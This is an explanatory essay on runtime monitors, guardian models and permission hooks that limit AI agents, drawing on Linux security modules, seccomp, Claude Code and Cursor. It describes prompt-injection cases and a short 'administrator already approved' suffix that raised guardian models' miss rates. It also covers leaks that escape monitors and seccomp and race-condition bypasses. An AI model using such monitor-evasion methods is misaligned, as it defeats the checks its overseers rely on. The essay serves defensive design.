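# Runtime monitors and guardian models as limits on what AI agents may do

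## Permissions, monitors and what it means to narrow them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a computer, for example by reading files, sending messages or running programs. A runtime monitor checks each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. The monitor can be a short script, a trained classifier or another language model. A language model that monitors a separate agent is called a guardian model. Monitors usually work alongside ordinary permission rules, which a person writes before the agent starts and plain code applies. The system's designer must decide in advance which prevails when the rules and the monitor conflict over an action. An important part of that decision is whether the monitor can only remove permissions or can also grant them.

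### An assistant with a mailbox

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on behalf of a user. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model emits a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments. The program around the model executes the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before emitting the next call. The model can affect files or a network only through calls that the surrounding program executes, so that program is the natural place for a permission check.

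Suppose an office assistant can read, send and delete mail, post to chat channels and run scripts. An employee asks it to summarize the week's mail about an office move and post the summary to the team's channel and the facilities department's channel. The company has given the assistant a static policy, which is a set of permission rules that someone fixed before the agent ran and that ordinary code applies without using a model. This policy lets the assistant read mail and post to the team's channel. The assistant needs a person's approval to post to any other channel, send mail to an outside address or run a script, and it may not delete mail. Each proposed call therefore gets one of three decisions: allow, ask (send it to a person for approval) or deny.

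*AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime that checks rules in a set order, so a broad "allow" further down the list cannot cancel a hard denial above it. The runtime applies hard denials first, then refuses anything that writes if the session is read-only, then applies denials specific to the run. Next it looks for the first matching rule of the host application, and then of the chosen permission mode. If nothing matches, the tool's own default determines whether the runtime asks for approval or allows the action. The outer limit consists of the static denials that no monitor, user request or agent can override during a run.

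A sandbox, by contrast, uses the operating system to restrict which files, network addresses and processes the agent can reach. It acts on what the running process tries to access, regardless of how the tool call is worded.

These limits most often guard against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent will read, in the hope of redirecting it. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, describe a travel agent that queries a compromised flight-search tool. The tool returns its results with an added instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker. The office assistant faces the same threat from anyone who can send it mail.

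Agents sometimes need to follow instructions found in outside content, so ignoring all of them would not solve the problem. Agents learn how to use a tool from its documentation, and an agent summarising one bug report may rightly follow a reference to another. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish legitimate instructions from illegitimate ones by where they came from and how far they change the task. *AIRGuard* (2026) turns this into a condition on actions. The task and the policy must justify the side effect, and a suggestion in something the agent read does not count as justification. A rule that matches tool names cannot check that condition.

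### Where a static policy runs out

The safety of a call depends partly on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a browser agent whose user tells it to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right permissions are access to one page and write access to one comment box. If the user next wants a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs the write access. An administrator could not have written either rule in advance, because each depends on the user's request. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, make the same point about an integration that is allowed to both read and export records. Some workflow needs the export, so the static policy permits it even when a user only asks to see last month's entries.

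Whether an action should be allowed also depends on what the agent has learned since it started. Posting to the team's channel may stop being harmless once the assistant has opened an email with salary figures in it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) has a rule for this pattern that can deny network communication after a read of sensitive local data, even where the policy permits each alone. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that only a check at run time can enforce a policy whose violation depends on earlier steps.

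*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tried removing every risky combination of permissions before the task began, and found that this also removed permissions that tasks legitimately needed. It recommends setting a fixed ceiling on permissions and enforcing the prohibitions during the run, though it did not test the run-time enforcement.

### What a monitor can be, and how it errs

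Some run-time checks don't need a model. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that handles mail and payments under three policies. It must not exceed a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, send anything after the user revokes access, or mail personal data to an unapproved address. A counter can check the transfer cap exactly, and a flag can do the same for revoked access. Whether a text contains personal data depends on its meaning, and whatever judges that will sometimes be wrong.

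*RATION* (2026) is a monitor that uses deterministic code to count tool use and intervenes when a total passes its threshold. Many other monitors use a language model somewhere in the decision. *NOMOS* (2026) places ShieldAgent and GuardAgent in this group, because ShieldAgent uses a model to reason over the rules and GuardAgent uses one to write guard code for each request. Even VeriGuard, which proves its policy code correct beforehand, uses a model at each check to map the agent's data onto the code's arguments.

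A model is useful as a monitor because it can handle ordinary language. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) compares two ways to establish that a user has confirmed a deletion. A keyword match fails when the user agrees in words that are not on the list, and a user who knows the keywords can trigger it at will. A guard model can interpret the meaning of the message. It should be a separate instance that sees only the user's message, because a guard that shares the agent's context is vulnerable to the same planted text as the agent.

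Two numbers describe how such a monitor errs. In Ray's definitions, the miss rate is the probability that the monitor passes an action given that the action violates the policy, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an action given that the action complies:

miss rate = P(pass | violation)  
false-alarm rate = P(flag | no violation)

A monitor typically produces a score and flags everything at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false alarms, sometimes to a very high rate. With the open model Gemma-2-9B as judge, one threshold Ray calibrated gave a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 78%. The miss rate can also rise when someone is trying to evade the monitor. When Ray added a single 16-token suffix claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven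 judges. These tests used short instruction strings rather than tool calls in context, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size.

### Taking the stricter decision

Put the three decisions in order of strictness, with deny above ask and ask above allow. A restrict-only monitor is one whose verdict can move a decision up this order and never down. The simplest way to build one is to compute both verdicts and take the stricter:

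decision(call) = stricter of { static policy(call), monitor(call) }

The stricter of two verdicts is "allow" only if both are "allow". So the calls that run without a person are those that both the static policy and the monitor allow, and there are never more of these than either would allow alone.

The same reasoning applies to the calls that can run at all, with or without a person's approval. The stricter verdict avoids "deny" only if both verdicts do, so the set of these calls is also an intersection. Both arguments hold for any monitor, including one that is mistaken, controlled by an attacker, or answering at random. Zhu and Wang give an equally short proof of this property for their own gateway, where a classifier interprets the user's request. The gateway accepts a call only if it satisfies the static policy, so a compromised classifier cannot turn a static denial into an acceptance.

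This ordering works only if these three decisions are the only ones available. Zhu and Wang's gateway can also ask the user to clarify, save a draft or run a preflight check, and they warn that their six outcomes cannot be ranked on a single scale. A monitor that rewrites a call raises a separate problem, because it produces a new call that the static policy has not checked. The intersection result covers the new call only if the code puts it through the policy again.

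### Combinations that widen

Designers have other ways to merge two verdicts. A union takes the less strict verdict, so a call runs if either component allows it. Under an override, the monitor's verdict replaces the static policy's. An approving monitor has a narrower power. It can change the static policy's "ask" to "allow", in which case no person sees the call. In the simplest version, the monitor receives only the calls marked "ask", and static allowances and denials stand.

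The table shows how six calls by the office assistant are handled under each of the four combinations. The monitor's verdicts are invented. Only the verdict on call 5 is wrong, because an injected email misled the monitor into classifying the deletion of old messages as something the user wants.

| Proposed call | Static policy | Monitor | Stricter of the two | Union | Override | Approving monitor |
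|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read this week's mail | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| 2. Post a password found in a mail to the team's channel | allow | deny | deny | allow | deny | allow |
| 3. Post the summary to the facilities channel, as requested | ask | allow | ask | allow | allow | allow |
| 4. Run a script attached to an incoming mail | ask | deny | deny | ask | deny | deny |
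| 5. Delete old mail | deny | allow | deny | allow | allow | deny |
| 6. Mail the summary to an outside address | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask |

The static policy alone lets calls 1 and 2 run without human approval. Taking the stricter verdict leaves only call 1. This keeps the password private, but the employee must still approve call 3, which they had explicitly requested. Taking the union lets four of the six calls run without approval, including the leak and the deletion.

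The override is harder to classify because it stops call 2, which the static policy would have run, and allows calls 3 and 5, which the static policy would not have run. In the architecture described in *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the agent's software can tighten its own limits freely, but any change that grants something new needs the operator's cryptographic signature, however much it also revokes. This is sensible because an attacker needs only one newly permitted call. A change is therefore a narrowing if every call that may run afterwards could also have run before, and a widening otherwise.

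The approving monitor leaves the denial of call 5 in place but lets the password through, because the static policy allowed call 2 and the monitor was never shown it. A designer can fix this by showing the monitor every call and letting it tighten any verdict but loosen only an "ask". Calls 1 and 3 then run, call 6 waits for a person, and calls 2, 4 and 5 are refused. That is the best possible column for these six calls, though the monitor's one mistake happened to fall on a call that the outer limit covered.

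### Wider than what?

Whether an approving monitor widens the agent's permissions depends on how we read the static policy. When the monitor changes "ask" to "allow" for call 3, the call runs without asking the employee. That is a widening if the policy describes what the agent may do on its own, but not if it describes what the agent may do with consent, because the employee could already have approved the call.

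The monitor can also be compared with the person who answers the prompts, and people differ. If the employee reads every request and would have refused to run the script in call 4, a monitor that wrongly approved it would let through something the old arrangement stopped. If the employee clicks yes to everything, the static policy and the employee together let calls 3, 4 and 6 run. The approving monitor in the table refuses call 4, so it allows less than the employee it partly replaces. Relative to a given person, the monitor widens what the agent may do on exactly those calls that it approves and the person would have refused. The number of such calls has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the architecture.

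This also weakens the case for pure restriction. A restrict-only monitor that turns many "allow" verdicts into "ask" sends more prompts to the same person. One of the attackers Zhu and Wang list floods reviewers with plausible requests until they tire and approve without looking. A monitor with a high false-alarm rate could have much the same effect without an attacker.

A monitor can also be compared with its own earlier state. When *RATION* interrupts an agent for passing a behavioural threshold, it raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value to avoid repeated interruptions. A limit of 20 messages would become 30, and then 45. The monitor never permits anything the static policy forbids, since hard violations stay blocked throughout, but each increase lets the agent do more than the monitor previously allowed.

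### Fewer calls, same effects

The intersection result is about sets of calls, but the company cares about what happens to its mail. One permitted call to a general interpreter can do almost anything. If the employee approves a single script, it can read the mailbox, post to any channel and delete every message. The static denial of call 5 doesn't prevent this, because the script never calls the delete tool. Only a boundary on effects, such as a sandbox, still applies. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guard with formally verified rules, stops calls to tools whose effects it cannot model. In one of its two test settings, these made up 13% of all the calls it stopped. The rule covers general shell commands, so a coding agent could hardly work under it.

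Qin and colleagues respond by having the gate judge an action by its effects, such as reading a secret or writing to a protected file, instead of by its name. Of 32 attacks designed to evade detection, a blocklist of names and stated intentions allowed 75%, while a monitor that traced what the program opened as it ran allowed none. They state that their guarantee holds only as far as the estimate of effects is sound, and they leave open how to produce a sound estimate for arbitrary shell commands.

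Harmless calls can also add up to a harmful sequence. Reading a secret and sending data over the network may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the secret. A monitor that remembers earlier calls in the run can catch that. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that even such a monitor cannot reliably catch. A scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal whether a slot is free but not why another slot is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the busy block is an ordinary meeting and Thursday when the block is a confidential interview. Each offer names a free slot and breaks no rule, so the dependence on the secret shows only when someone compares the two runs. A monitor can therefore catch the leak only by comparing runs or by accepting false alarms. Nine language models approved almost all the actions when they judged them one by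 one, but objected when they saw both runs together. This proves that such leaks can escape a monitor, but not that agents often leak secrets this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every class of failure that Pandey and colleagues tried on it.

No unsafe action ran to completion in Zhu and Wang's end-to-end trials with real models. But the gateway accepted authority beyond what the user had requested at rates between 9% and 27%, in drafts that had not yet run. The static policy allowed all of this extra authority, which is why Zhu and Wang call narrowing necessary but insufficient.

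Blocking a call also changes what the agent proposes next. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate that blocked 78% of its calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. For a lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that refusals redirect the agent, sometimes to something worse. Although a restrict-only monitor never gives an individual call more permission, it does not guarantee that every run is safer.

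### What makes a limit hold

A rule for combining verdicts is only as reliable as the mechanism that applies it. The standard test for such a mechanism comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force. The report sets out the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program may do. The monitor must always be invoked, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

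The "always invoked" requirement rules out any check that an agent can choose to skip. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent can skip consulting the policy, from enforced compliance, where no action can execute without passing through the check. A script that bypasses the posting tool and reaches the chat service directly violates this requirement, even if the check on the posting tool is perfect.

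Tamper-proofing means that the agent cannot alter the rules. If the office assistant's scripts can write to the file that holds its static policy, a script could change the policy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) goes further and requires the policy to be outside the model's context, write access and influence. This requirement also covers supporting data, such as the list of approved payment accounts, none of which may come from model output, even when someone is drafting the policy.

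Guardian models fail the requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify. Anderson faulted a commercial operating system of the day because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and nobody can verify a language model with billions of parameters either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a probabilistic monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can search systematically for requests that get through.

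How much this matters depends on how the verdicts are combined. If code takes the stricter verdict, only the static policy and the few lines that compare the two verdicts must pass Anderson's test. The guardian model can be large, opaque and wrong without endangering the outer limit. If it crashes, the assistant either stops, because the system fails closed, or continues under the static policy alone, because the system fails open (permits the action when the check breaks down). But Anderson observed that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements. By that reasoning, a guardian model that can turn "ask" into "allow" belongs to the apparatus for every call marked "ask", and it cannot meet the requirement of smallness. If this kind of monitor fails open, the call runs without review by a person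 or a model.

One position is that monitors should only restrict. Zhu and Wang write that the layer that interprets a request "may narrow static authority but never widen it". The other position is that monitors may also approve, within an outer limit that they cannot move. *APPA* (2026) takes the second approach. Every approving authority in its design has a mandate declared in advance, and nothing the model writes can extend it. The designers of the Linux kernel's security checks, of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and of Chrome's browsing agent have all had to choose between these positions or combine them.

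## Linux security modules and seccomp: kernel checks that can refuse but not grant

In 2001, Linux developers argued over whether security checks added to the kernel should be able to grant access or only refuse it. The kernel is the part of the operating system that carries out every program's requests to open files, start processes or use the network. In March of that year, the United States National Security Agency presented SELinux, a set of kernel changes that added stricter access rules. Several other groups maintained rival changes. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, asked for a general framework that could load any group's rules as a module. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework, usually called LSM.

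Linux already had permission rules, under which each file's owner decides who else may read or change it. Most of the groups wanted modules that could refuse some of the access these rules allow. A few also wanted modules that could grant access the rules deny, and some wanted to replace the rules altogether.

Modules act through hooks, points in the kernel's code where it calls a function the module supplies. A restrictive hook only lets the module refuse an access that the kernel was about to permit, while an authoritative hook also lets it grant one that the kernel was about to refuse. LSM's developers chose restrictive hooks, with one exception.

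### One file access

Suppose a program that Ana is running tries to open a payroll file.

1. The program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and gives the file's path name.
2. The kernel looks up the name and finds the inode, its internal record of the file.
3. The kernel checks for ordinary errors, such as an attempt to write to a read-only disk.
4. The kernel compares Ana's identity with the file's owner and permissions.
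5. The kernel calls the module's hook function and passes it the inode and the requested operation.
6. If the module permits the access, the kernel opens the file.

A refusal at step 3 or 4 ends the call with an error before the module's function runs, so the module cannot overturn it. Wright and colleagues print the kernel's code for creating a directory, which follows the same order. The code runs two checks and exits if either fails. It then calls the hook before reaching the line that creates the directory.

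The hook's position deep inside the kernel also prevents a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. A module can intercept system calls as they arrive without any change to the kernel, but at that point the file is only a name in the program's memory. The program could change that name after the module checks it and before the kernel uses it. By the time the kernel reaches an LSM hook, it has turned the name into an inode, so the module checks the same object that the kernel will open.

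### The argument over authoritative hooks

Developers discussed the question at a USENIX conference in June 2001. Ratliff (2001) reports in *Kernel Security Extensions USENIX BOF Summary* a general consensus to start with only restrictive hooks and add permissive ones later if they seemed necessary and prudent. The computer maker SGI still wanted authoritative hooks. In November, Cowan (2001) announced in *Authoritative Hooks* that LSM would not accept the patch adding them before it submitted its own work to the kernel developers.

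Cowan objected that the patch changed more of the kernel and made it more likely that a module would accidentally undermine the kernel's own checks or that LSM would introduce a bug into the kernel. He also feared that it would endanger the acceptance of LSM as a whole. Wright and colleagues explain that the change was so large because the kernel refuses many requests early, as soon as it detects an error, so a module that made the final decision would need many more hooks. Moving every access decision into a module would have made authoritative hooks easier to provide. But those decisions were mixed in with other code, and Wright and colleagues thought that separating them would almost certainly create security bugs.

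Casey Schaufler of SGI replied within half an hour, calling these concerns insignificant next to "the extreme limitations of the restrictive hook scheme" (Schaufler, 2001, *Re: Authoritative Hooks*). SGI had two features in mind that could not use restrictive hooks. One was access control lists, which let a file's owner name individual people who may use it. If the ordinary permissions refuse Ana's colleague Ben, a list that names him must override that refusal, which a restrictive hook cannot do.

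SGI's other feature was audit, a log of attempted accesses. Walsh, who had led SGI's work on the project, objected in *LSM changes for 2.5.59* (2003) that LSM could not support a kind of graded security in which the system logs violations of the stricter rules before it checks ownership permissions. If the kernel refuses an access without calling the module, the module cannot log the attempt. Cowan answered that audit logging to the standard she wanted would have required about six to ten times as many hooks.

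Schaufler also predicted that backward compatibility would make the choice hard to reverse. Wright and colleagues had left open a more radical design for later, but two decades on, Schaufler, posting as cschaufler (2022), confirmed in *Authoritative hooks* that a hook still cannot grant an access that the kernel would otherwise deny.

Much of the case for restrictive hooks concerned the difficulty of changing an existing kernel and getting the change accepted. The designer of a new system can ignore that difficulty, but any system runs the risk that a faulty module will undermine the checks beneath it.

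### What a faulty module can still do

If a bug makes the module permit everything, Ana's machine still enforces the ownership permissions it had before anyone loaded the module. If the bug makes the module refuse everything, the machine may become unusable, but nobody gains access to a file. Both outcomes follow from the intersection result.

The guarantee covers only the answer that the module returns. The module is ordinary C code with full access to the kernel's memory, so a stray write could corrupt the records that the earlier checks read. Wright and colleagues accept this risk, relying on careful programmers and on the rule that only root, the administrator's account, may load a module. They claim only that restrictive hooks make it "somewhat more difficult to erroneously grant access".

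The earlier checks also give little protection against a program running as root, which can traditionally open a file regardless of its permissions. The module may then be the only real limit, and a wrong "permit" removes it. A module also cannot refuse an operation that has no hook. Wright and colleagues concede that their coverage of low-level network components, such as routing tables, was somewhat limited.

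The measurements cover the hooks' effect on speed, but not how many attacks the modules stopped. The framework added at most 0.3% to kernel compile time. It reduced a web server's connection rate by about 5 to 7%, and with SELinux the reduction was 16 to 21%.

### The exception for capabilities

Linux capabilities divide root's power into separate privileges, which an administrator can give to particular processes. One of them lets a process ignore file permissions. Torvalds had asked that LSM support the capabilities code as an optional module. That code permits what an ownership check has just refused, so restrictive hooks, which can only refuse, could not implement it.

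LSM therefore included some permissive hooks. If Ana's identity fails the ownership check on the payroll file, the kernel then checks for the privilege to override file permissions. It allows the access only if the module grants that privilege.

The developers kept this exception small by building it on an existing function, `capable()`, which tested for a privilege. The kernel already contained more than 500 calls to `capable()`, and LSM made the function call the module. A module could therefore grant access only where the kernel already used a privilege to decide. Modules still had real power, and a reader's comment on Corbet (2008), *The return of authoritative hooks*, pointed to MultiAdm, a module that gave regular users extra capabilities.

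Corbet's article also describes how developers of containers, which are isolated groups of processes, wanted to give each container access to chosen devices. They tried putting the code in the device subsystem, then in its own security module, then in the capabilities module, and met objections each time. The version that seemed acceptable when Corbet wrote left the general LSM hooks restrictive and added separate permissive hooks next to them, so that the power to grant access was in a mechanism built for one purpose.

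### Several modules at once

In the 2002 design, the first module loaded determined whether to call any other module and how to combine the results, so it could discard a later module's refusal.

The kernel now combines security modules itself. It keeps a list of module functions for each hook and calls them in a configured order, according to Smalley, Fraser and Vance's *Linux Security Modules*, part of the kernel's documentation. The framework has no mechanism for removing a function from the list. The capabilities module always comes first. According to *Linux Security Module Usage*, also in the kernel's documentation, any number of "minor" modules may follow, along with at most one "major" module, a category for comprehensive systems such as SELinux.

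Schaufler calls the rule for combining Linux security modules "bail on fail", because one refusal is enough to stop the access. The capabilities module is on the same list as the others, so a later module can deny a privilege that the capabilities module would grant, but cannot grant one that the capabilities module refuses.

By 2022 Schaufler saw a drawback in the authoritative hooks he had once argued for. If one module granted access and another denied it, both decisions could not be final, so Linux could not have run several modules together. Another reader objected that in systems such as Windows, any denial overrides a grant. Schaufler replied that Linux already did this, and that a module still could not grant access under that rule.

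### Seccomp filters

An administrator loads security modules for a whole machine. Seccomp, short for "secure computing", lets a single process restrict itself. The process gives the kernel a small program called a filter, and the kernel runs it each time the process makes a system call. The filter can read the call's number and up to six arguments, and it returns an action that determines what the kernel does with the call.

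According to the Linux manual page *seccomp(2)*, child processes inherit their parent's filters, and filters stay in force when a process replaces itself with another program. A process can add more filters if the existing ones permit the call that installs them, but it cannot remove any.

If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them and applies the strictest action any of them returns. There are eight actions, and their full names all begin with `SECCOMP_RET_`.

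| Action, strictest first | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | Ends the whole process |
| `KILL_THREAD` | Ends the thread that made the call |
| `TRAP` | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal |
| `ERRNO` | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chose |
| `USER_NOTIF` | Holds the call and notifies a supervisor process |
| `TRACE` | Notifies an attached tracer, such as a debugger, before running the call |
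| `LOG` | Records the action and runs the call |
| `ALLOW` | Runs the call |

Suppose a launcher installs filter A and then starts a program. Filter A returns `ERRNO` for the call that opens a network socket and `ALLOW` for everything else. The program then installs filter B, which returns `KILL_PROCESS` for the call that creates a directory and `ALLOW` for everything else. If the program tries to open a socket, B returns `ALLOW` and A returns `ERRNO`, so the program receives an error and keeps running. If it tries to create a directory, A returns `ALLOW` and B returns `KILL_PROCESS`, so the kernel ends the program. The program can read a file because both filters allow it.

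Installing B first would not change any of these results. The order affects only smaller details. For example, if both filters return `ERRNO` with different error numbers, the program receives the newer filter's number.

Seccomp also fails closed when a filter contains a mistake or a program it relies on is missing. If a filter returns an unknown action, the kernel kills the process. If a filter refers a call to a supervisor or tracer and none is attached, the call fails with an error.

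### How a refusal can help an attacker

Filters can only take calls away, but it would still be unsafe to let anyone install one on any program. A filter can block a call with the `ERRNO` action and set the error number to 0, which the program reads as success.

Some Linux programs run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them. If root owns such a program, it starts as root, and a well-written one soon calls `setuid` to drop to an ordinary user's privileges. An attacker with an ordinary account could install a filter that skips `setuid` and returns 0, which signals success, and then start the program. The program would continue as if it had given up root's privileges but would still have them, perhaps while taking input from the attacker. The filter would cause this without granting any privileges, by blocking a call that the program needs to run safely.

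Linux closes this route with a setting called `no_new_privs`. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that starting a program can normally give a process privileges it did not have before. Once a process has set `no_new_privs`, starting another program no longer gives it extra privileges. The kernel accepts a filter only from a process that has this setting or already holds a powerful administrative capability. An ordinary user's filter can therefore never apply to a program with more privileges than the process that installed it.

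### What a filter cannot see

A seccomp filter can read a system call's arguments, but when an argument is a memory address, it cannot read what is stored there. When a program tries to open a file, the filter receives only the address of the path name, so it can block opening files in general but not the payroll file in particular. Because the filter's decision doesn't depend on the name, a program cannot get around it by changing the name after the check. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering is meant to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach, and the documentation leaves rules about a program's behaviour to other mechanisms, such as an LSM.

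A carelessly written filter can also miss calls it was meant to stop. Some processors accept the same call under two numbering schemes, so a filter must check which scheme a call uses. Otherwise, a call forbidden by its number in one scheme can get through under the other. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing permitted calls instead of forbidden ones. A list of forbidden calls needs an update whenever the kernel gains a dangerous new call, and a program can often get past it by writing the same value in a different form.

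A process that traces another can replace the other's system call while the kernel holds it. Before Linux 4.8, the kernel did not run its seccomp filters again after such a change, so a process could escape its own restrictions by tracing another process and changing that process's calls. The kernel now checks the new call as well, although its documentation still describes the old behaviour.

### Handing the decision to a supervisor

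Since Linux 5.0, a filter can pass a call to a supervisor, a separate process outside the kernel. According to the Linux man page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, when the filter returns `USER_NOTIF`, the kernel suspends the calling thread and sends the supervisor the call's number and arguments. A supervisor with enough privilege can also read the program's memory, so it can find the path name that the filter could not read.

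The supervisor can refuse the request or carry it out itself, then give the kernel a return value to pass back to the program. In both cases, the original call never runs. Since Linux 5.5, the supervisor can also answer "continue", which tells the kernel to run the program's original call.

The manual page includes a sample supervisor for the call that creates directories. If the path begins with `/tmp/`, the supervisor creates the directory itself and reports success. If the path begins with `./`, it answers "continue". It returns an error for almost any other path.

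Suppose a supervisor used this mechanism to enforce a security rule. One thread tries to create `./sub`, and the kernel suspends that thread. The supervisor reads the path and returns "continue". Before the kernel resumes the call, a second thread that shares the same memory overwrites the path with `/srv/sub`. The kernel then reads the new path and tries to create a directory that the supervisor would have refused. LSM avoids this race by checking inodes. The manual page warns that the seccomp mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions".

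A supervisor can avoid this race by carrying out the request itself. It copies the arguments into its own memory, checks the copy and makes the call with it, so later changes by the program have no effect. After reading the arguments and before using them, it must still confirm that the program is waiting for an answer, because a signal may have interrupted the call and the program may have reused that memory for something else.

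A supervisor that carries out the request itself can also grant a process more than its own permissions allow, which no filter can do. For example, a container's manager can attach a disk that the container has no permission to attach. If the manager misjudges a request, the container gets something the kernel would have refused.

The "continue" response does not have this effect, because the kernel still applies its ordinary checks to the resumed call. The Linux man-pages therefore advise using this response only when it is certain that the kernel or another mechanism would stop an unsafe rewritten call. For example, the manager can safely answer "continue" when a container asks to attach temporary in-memory storage, which the kernel already allows it to do. If the container swaps in a request to attach a disk while it waits, the kernel will refuse it.

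## Hooks in coding agents: what a block, an approval and a crash each do

Coding agents let users attach their own checks, called hooks, to tool calls. A hook is usually a short script that the agent's software runs before the call. The restrictive hooks in the Linux kernel can only refuse an access, but a coding agent's hook can often approve a call too. The effect of that approval depends on the static rules that also apply.

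### How a hook and a rule combine

Suppose a developer named Maya asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug, and the agent proposes to run `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. Before the command runs, Claude Code sends Maya's hook a description of the call, including the tool's name, the full command and the current directory. According to Anthropic, the hook can be a script, a web service, a tool on a connected server, a prompt to a Claude model, or a second agent that can read files before it answers. The last two are guardian models. Claude Code runs the hook itself, so the agent cannot skip it.

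Maya can also write static rules that allow, ask about or deny particular tools and commands. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even when a narrower rule also matches. If Maya denies every `aws` command, to use Anthropic's example, she cannot make an exception by allowing `aws s3 ls`.

The hook returns its result through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, and through the text it prints. Exit code 2 blocks the call. Exit code 0 with no text leaves the decision to the rules. A hook can also exit with 0 and print "deny", "ask" or "allow" as its decision. The table shows how Claude Code combines each result with the strictest rule that matches the call.

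| Hook result | Deny rule | Ask rule | Allow rule | No matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "deny", or exit code 2 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| "ask" | Refuses | Asks Maya | Asks Maya | Asks Maya |
| "allow" | Refuses | Asks Maya | Runs | Runs |
| No decision | Refuses | Asks Maya | Runs | Asks Maya |

The last column applies to a command such as `npm test` in Manual mode, where Claude Code asks before running most commands but runs some read-only ones, such as `ls`, without asking.

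The hook can make any outcome stricter, but it can loosen only the default prompt for calls that match no rule. If the hook returns "allow" for such a call, Claude Code runs it without asking Maya. If she has written an ask rule for the call, she still gets the prompt. In the terms used earlier, the hook is an approving monitor, and the deny rules are its outer limit.

A hook's refusal also overrides most other settings. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains that hooks run before Claude Code checks the permission mode, so a "deny" blocks the call even in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips permission prompts. An organisation can use this to enforce a rule on employees who turn the prompts off.

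Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, as it stood in May 2026, described Claude Code's deny and ask rules as applying whatever a hook returns. Some guides say that "allow" skips all permission checks, but they have been out of date since at least then. Older hooks may use "approve" and "block", which Claude Code still accepts and treats as "allow" and "deny", so an old script that approves a call is subject to the same limits as a new one.

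### When there are several hooks

Maya's company might install one hook and her project another. Claude Code runs all the matching hooks in parallel, waits for them to finish and applies the strictest decision, much as Linux does with several seccomp filters, so one hook's "allow" cannot cancel another's "deny". A "deny" does not stop the other hooks from running, so a hook that logs every command will also log the denied ones.

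A hook can also rewrite a call, for example by adding a safety option to a command. Claude Code then checks its permission rules against the rewritten call, as the intersection result requires. Anthropic warns that if two hooks rewrite the same call, Claude Code does not merge their changes or guarantee which version will run, and it advises against having more than one hook rewrite the same tool's input.

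### Approvals that the table leaves out

Claude Code has other ways to approve a call, and some of them reach further than an "allow" from the hook described so far.

The first is a different type of hook, `PermissionRequest`, which runs when Claude Code is about to show a permission prompt and can answer it for Maya. Anthropic advises keeping such a hook as narrow as possible, because one that matches every tool would approve every permission prompt, including those for file writes and shell commands. Taken literally, that includes the prompts her own ask rules produce. An ask rule guarantees that Claude Code will request approval, but not that a person will answer the request.

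A sandbox can also replace some approval prompts. If a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox and keeps its default settings, sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt, even if an ask rule covers the whole shell tool. More specific ask rules, such as one for `git push`, still produce a prompt. Anthropic reasons that the sandbox's limits on files and network addresses substitute for the general prompt. More commands run without a person's approval, but the operating system limits their effects.

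The largest exception is a "mod", a plugin containing JavaScript functions that Claude Code runs inside its own process. A mod can return its decision after the hooks have returned theirs. According to Anthropic, if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has blocked. If either is present, the block stands by default, though an organisation can let mods override deny rules.

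Whether Claude Code's static deny rules form an outer limit depends on the installation. They do for an employee on a managed machine, unless the administrator decides otherwise. For an individual developer, hooks cannot override the rules, but a mod that the developer has installed can. The rules then don't protect against a mistake in the mod's code, though one could say that the developer gave permission by installing the mod.

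### What Cursor users asked for

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its hooks can also return "allow", "ask" and "deny". In *Support authoritative allow, deny, and ask verdicts from hooks*, the user ragnoroct complained that only "deny" made a real difference, because "allow" and "ask" did not override Cursor's permissions file or the editor's stored list of approved commands. The user wanted all three to take priority, so that a project's hooks could define "real policy".

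A Cursor employee replied that the company had an open bug ticket for the missing effect, that only "deny" worked for now, and that the report had raised the ticket's priority.

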